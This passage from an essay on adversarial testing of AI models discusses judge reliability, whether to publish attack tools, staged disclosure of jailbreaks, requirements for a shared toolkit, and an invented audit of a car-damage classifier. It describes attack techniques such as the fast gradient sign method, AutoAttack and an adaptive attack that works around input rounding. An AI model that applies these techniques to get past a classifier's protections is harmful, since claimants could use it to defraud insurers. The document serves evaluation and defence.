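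A failed test is less reliable for a chatbot than for an image classifier, because the judge that flags the chatbot's answers may be wrong. A person should read a sample of the flagged answers before anyone rejects a chatbot based on its score.

The law could accidentally turn a minimum test into a sufficient one. If a harmonised European standard named one fixed suite as the way to show robustness to adversarial examples, a developer who passed it could claim the presumption of compliance for that requirement and would have little legal reason to test further. The standard could avoid this by also requiring an adaptive attack.

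### Do public attack tools help attackers?

A tool that helps testers find a model's failures can also help attackers find them. Security specialists have argued for years about the same problem with offensive security tools, which companies use to test their own networks by trying to break into them. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes the two sides. Critics say that free tools help attackers, who no longer have to develop their own. Supporters say that the tools educate defenders, keep professional testers up to date and bring new people into the industry. Litvak found very little evidence for either view, although attackers were clearly using more open-source tools.

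Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* has since provided figures that favour the critics. Kenna sells software for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, and it commissioned the Cyentia Institute to do the analysis. The data cover almost 60,000 software vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Code for exploiting the vulnerability was public for 6.5% of them, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. The share that attackers exploited was therefore

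$$\frac{1.3}{6.5} = 20\% \ \text{with public code}, \qquad \frac{3.7 - 1.3}{100 - 6.5} \approx 2.6\% \ \text{without}$$

Among the vulnerabilities that attackers did exploit, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much activity, across six times as many organisations.

When exploit code came out before the vendor's fix, exploitation happened 98 days earlier on average. Early release didn't seem to help defenders, who took an average of 63 days to fix those vulnerabilities, compared with 53 when the fix came first. Security companies also tended to take longer to release signatures for detecting the attacks.

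These figures don't prove that publishing the code caused the attacks. People may write exploit code mainly for popular software, which attackers would choose anyway. Kenna tested only two other explanations for the 98 days, faster fixes and faster detection, though it claims to have ruled out all the alternatives. Still, the evidence is strong enough that anyone who wants to publish exploit code before a fix exists should have to justify it.

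Machine-learning models are harder to fix than ordinary software. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that programmers can often write a software patch within weeks, and that the patch removes the vulnerability completely and can reach users automatically. Adversarial training removes only some of a classifier's failures and lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) cites their conclusion when discussing whether companies should release whole models. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly concerned with people who use AI to deceive others, for example by faking a chief executive's voice, and less with attacks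 on models.

Their method is still useful for attack tools. They ask whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway, whether attackers could use it, and whether defenders could act on it. The formula for the fast gradient sign method fits on one line of a published paper, so a skilled attacker gains little from a library's code. Most outsiders also can't run it on a company's model, because they don't have the parameters. But anyone who can copy text can use a working jailbreak. As for defenders, a developer can update a chatbot on its own servers for everyone at once, but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

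There is little direct evidence that public tools have led to attacks on models, although few companies look for such attacks. The clearest recent case involves CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool that attacks networks, not models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework*, the security company ThreatBook withdrew the tool's free version in November 2026 after attackers used it in several campaigns. Verified companies can still get a closed version. ThreatBook warned users about copies that might appear elsewhere, which it can't withdraw.

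### The defenders' reply, and restricted release

Defenders reply that they can't measure a weakness without a tool that exploits it. Secrecy would also make faulty tools harder to detect, since Cinà and colleagues found the errors in attack libraries by running public code. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* adds that many companies have no in-house staff for adversarial testing. But defenders benefit only if they use the tools, and many don't. For image classifiers, both the harm and the benefit of public attack code have probably been small so far.

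Restricting a tool to approved buyers only partly works. Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing networks, checks its customers, yet *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) reports that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running pirated copies. Enforcement later helped. By Fortra's own count, given in SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*, the number of unauthorised copies fell by 80% after it worked with Microsoft and a health-sector security group to bring lawsuits and seize domains, but few university teams could afford such a campaign.

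A staged release makes some material public at once and delays the rest. Mozilla has published 179 tests for language models and offers paying customers nearly 500 more that are not yet public. It plans to publish more as it discloses new vulnerabilities. The delay gives customers time to prepare, but companies that can't pay get the warning later. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest other ways to limit a release, such as publishing an idea without the code or sharing a tool only with other researchers. They also describe how two students rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 language model before the company had fully released it, which suggests that a delay may end sooner than planned.

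AI may make such delays more common. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks, expects the most advanced work to move to private groups because AI models learn from published techniques and help less skilled attackers use them. He acknowledges that this would make the field harder for newcomers to learn.

Some testers do not yet give developers advance warning. The security company Dreadnode published harmful answers from one of Meta's models in a paper about an automated testing agent. A co-author told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated the disclosure with Meta (*AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, 2026). Reporting success rates without the full answers would have been enough to show what the agent could do.

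On this evidence, testers should publish attack algorithms, verifiers and test harnesses, because outside checking has found real faults in these tools and publishing them helps attackers little. They should send prompts that work against a current model to its developer, and publish them only after the developer has had time to respond.

### What the toolkit needs

The table lists nine requirements for a shared toolkit, each with the failure that shows why it is needed. For hidden test data, that failure is a risk rather than a documented case.

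| Requirement | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| A declared threat model | A paper reported 70% accuracy with a budget large enough to turn every image grey |
| Reference code with known-answer tests | One library's Auto-PGD returned without attacking anything |
| A fixed suite with room for adaptive attacks | MeanSparse gained two points under AutoAttack and lost them to an adaptive attack |
| A common specification format | Teams wrote incompatible parsers for VNN-LIB 1.0 |
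| Recorded versions and budgets | A study compared 392 attempts per prompt with one |
| Reported uncertainty | DEEPSEC compared attacks without error margins |
| Isolation | Models under test reached real organisations |
| Partly hidden test data | Developers can train on public prompts |
| Paid maintenance | Most attack libraries have stopped changing |

**Known-answer tests** can be very small. On the two-input linear model used earlier, the fast gradient sign method must lower the score to −0.15. On the version that rounds its inputs, the method will find nothing, and the tool should warn that the gradient is zero. The code should then reproduce the published score of a public classifier. Sharma and colleagues do a similar check before they add a defence to their system, recording its published result, the result they obtained and the file formats the defence needs. Without that baseline,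 they could not tell whether a later drop in performance came from combining two defences or from code that was already faulty.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording a tool's exact release or commit, the date, and the versions of the machine-learning frameworks and other installed software. Inspect, for example, was at version 0.3.224 in May 2026 and had reached 0.3.288 by 7 November, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). "Tested with Inspect" could therefore refer to any of dozens of versions.

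Repeating a test reduces only one of several sources of uncertainty. Lempinen and colleagues argue that a single run is not enough for a language model because its answers vary, and their software lets the tester choose how many times to repeat a test. Suppose an attack succeeds in 10 of 25 test cases. If the cases are a random sample of a larger group, the estimated success rate for the whole group is 40%, plus or minus about 19 points. Running the same 25 cases again won't narrow that margin, and it won't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

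Someone has to pay to maintain shared tools. Owotogbe and colleagues note that work on research software may decline once the paper is published or the grant ends. Companies now maintain several of the main tools for testing language models, including Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak and OpenAI's Promptfoo. Their money keeps the software current, but OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it also sells models that Promptfoo can test. Public code and known-answer tests that outsiders can run would reduce this conflict, and a shared fund from several companies and governments would reduce it further.

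### A model test report

In an invented example, an insurer wants to buy a classifier that sorts photographs of damaged cars into ten types of damage. A claimant might alter a photograph to get a larger payment. The contract requires at least 60% accuracy on a hidden set of 1,000 photographs, counting a photograph as wrong if any attack in an independent auditor's report succeeds on it.

| Item | Entry |
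|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.3, an ONNX file, with a checksum that reveals any later change |
| Threat model | The attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255, wants any wrong answer and has the model's parameters |
| Specification | One VNN-LIB 2.0 query per photograph, assuming exact arithmetic |
| Test data | 1,000 photographs that only the auditor has, and 1,000 practice photographs that the developer also has |
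| Software and hardware | Exact version of every program, with all settings, and the model of graphics card |
| Known-answer tests | The attack suite came within 0.1 points of a public model's published score, and the verifier solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems |
| Unaltered photographs | 900 correct |
| AutoAttack, standard settings | 620 still correct |
| Adaptive attack | 580 still correct after 40 hours' work by an engineer who did not build the model |
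| Verifier, 300 seconds per photograph | 210 proved robust |
| Attacker with ten uploads who sees only the answer | Succeeded on 27 of the 900 photographs |
| Isolation | The test machine had no network connection, and a trial message to an outside server did not arrive |
| Maintenance | The developer pays the auditor to repeat the known-answer tests every three months and after each software update |

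AutoAttack made the model misclassify 280 of the 900 photographs it had classified correctly. The engineer then noticed that the model rounds pixel values before classifying them, replaced the rounding with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient, and got the model to misclassify another 40. The model's accuracy under attack is 58%, so it fails the contract's test, which it would have passed at 62% if the engineer had used only AutoAttack.

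The auditor ran the verifier only on the 580 photographs that survived both attacks. It proved 210 robust and timed out on the other 370, which took about 31 hours. The model's true robust accuracy on the hidden photographs is therefore between 21% and 58%, if rounding in the computer's arithmetic doesn't invalidate any proofs.

The report also gives a margin of error for new photographs of the same kind. For the upper figure, it is

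$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{1000}} \approx 0.031$$

or about three points either way, giving a range of 55% to 61%. The contract specifies the hidden set, so the model fails. If the contract had required 60% on all future photographs, the auditor could not have been sure that the model fell short.

The auditor also ran AutoAttack on the practice photographs to check whether the developer had tuned the model to them, and the model still classified 640 correctly. The two-point difference is within the margin of about four points for comparing two sets of this size, so there is no sign of tuning.

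The insurer may care most about the attacker with ten uploads, who succeeded on only 3% of the photographs. It could accept the model anyway and have a person review expensive claims. But the 3% applies only to the attack the auditor tried, and a claimant with a leaked copy of the model could succeed much more often. If the developer removes the rounding and submits a new version, the auditor will have to repeat every test, and the engineer will have to design a new adaptive attack.
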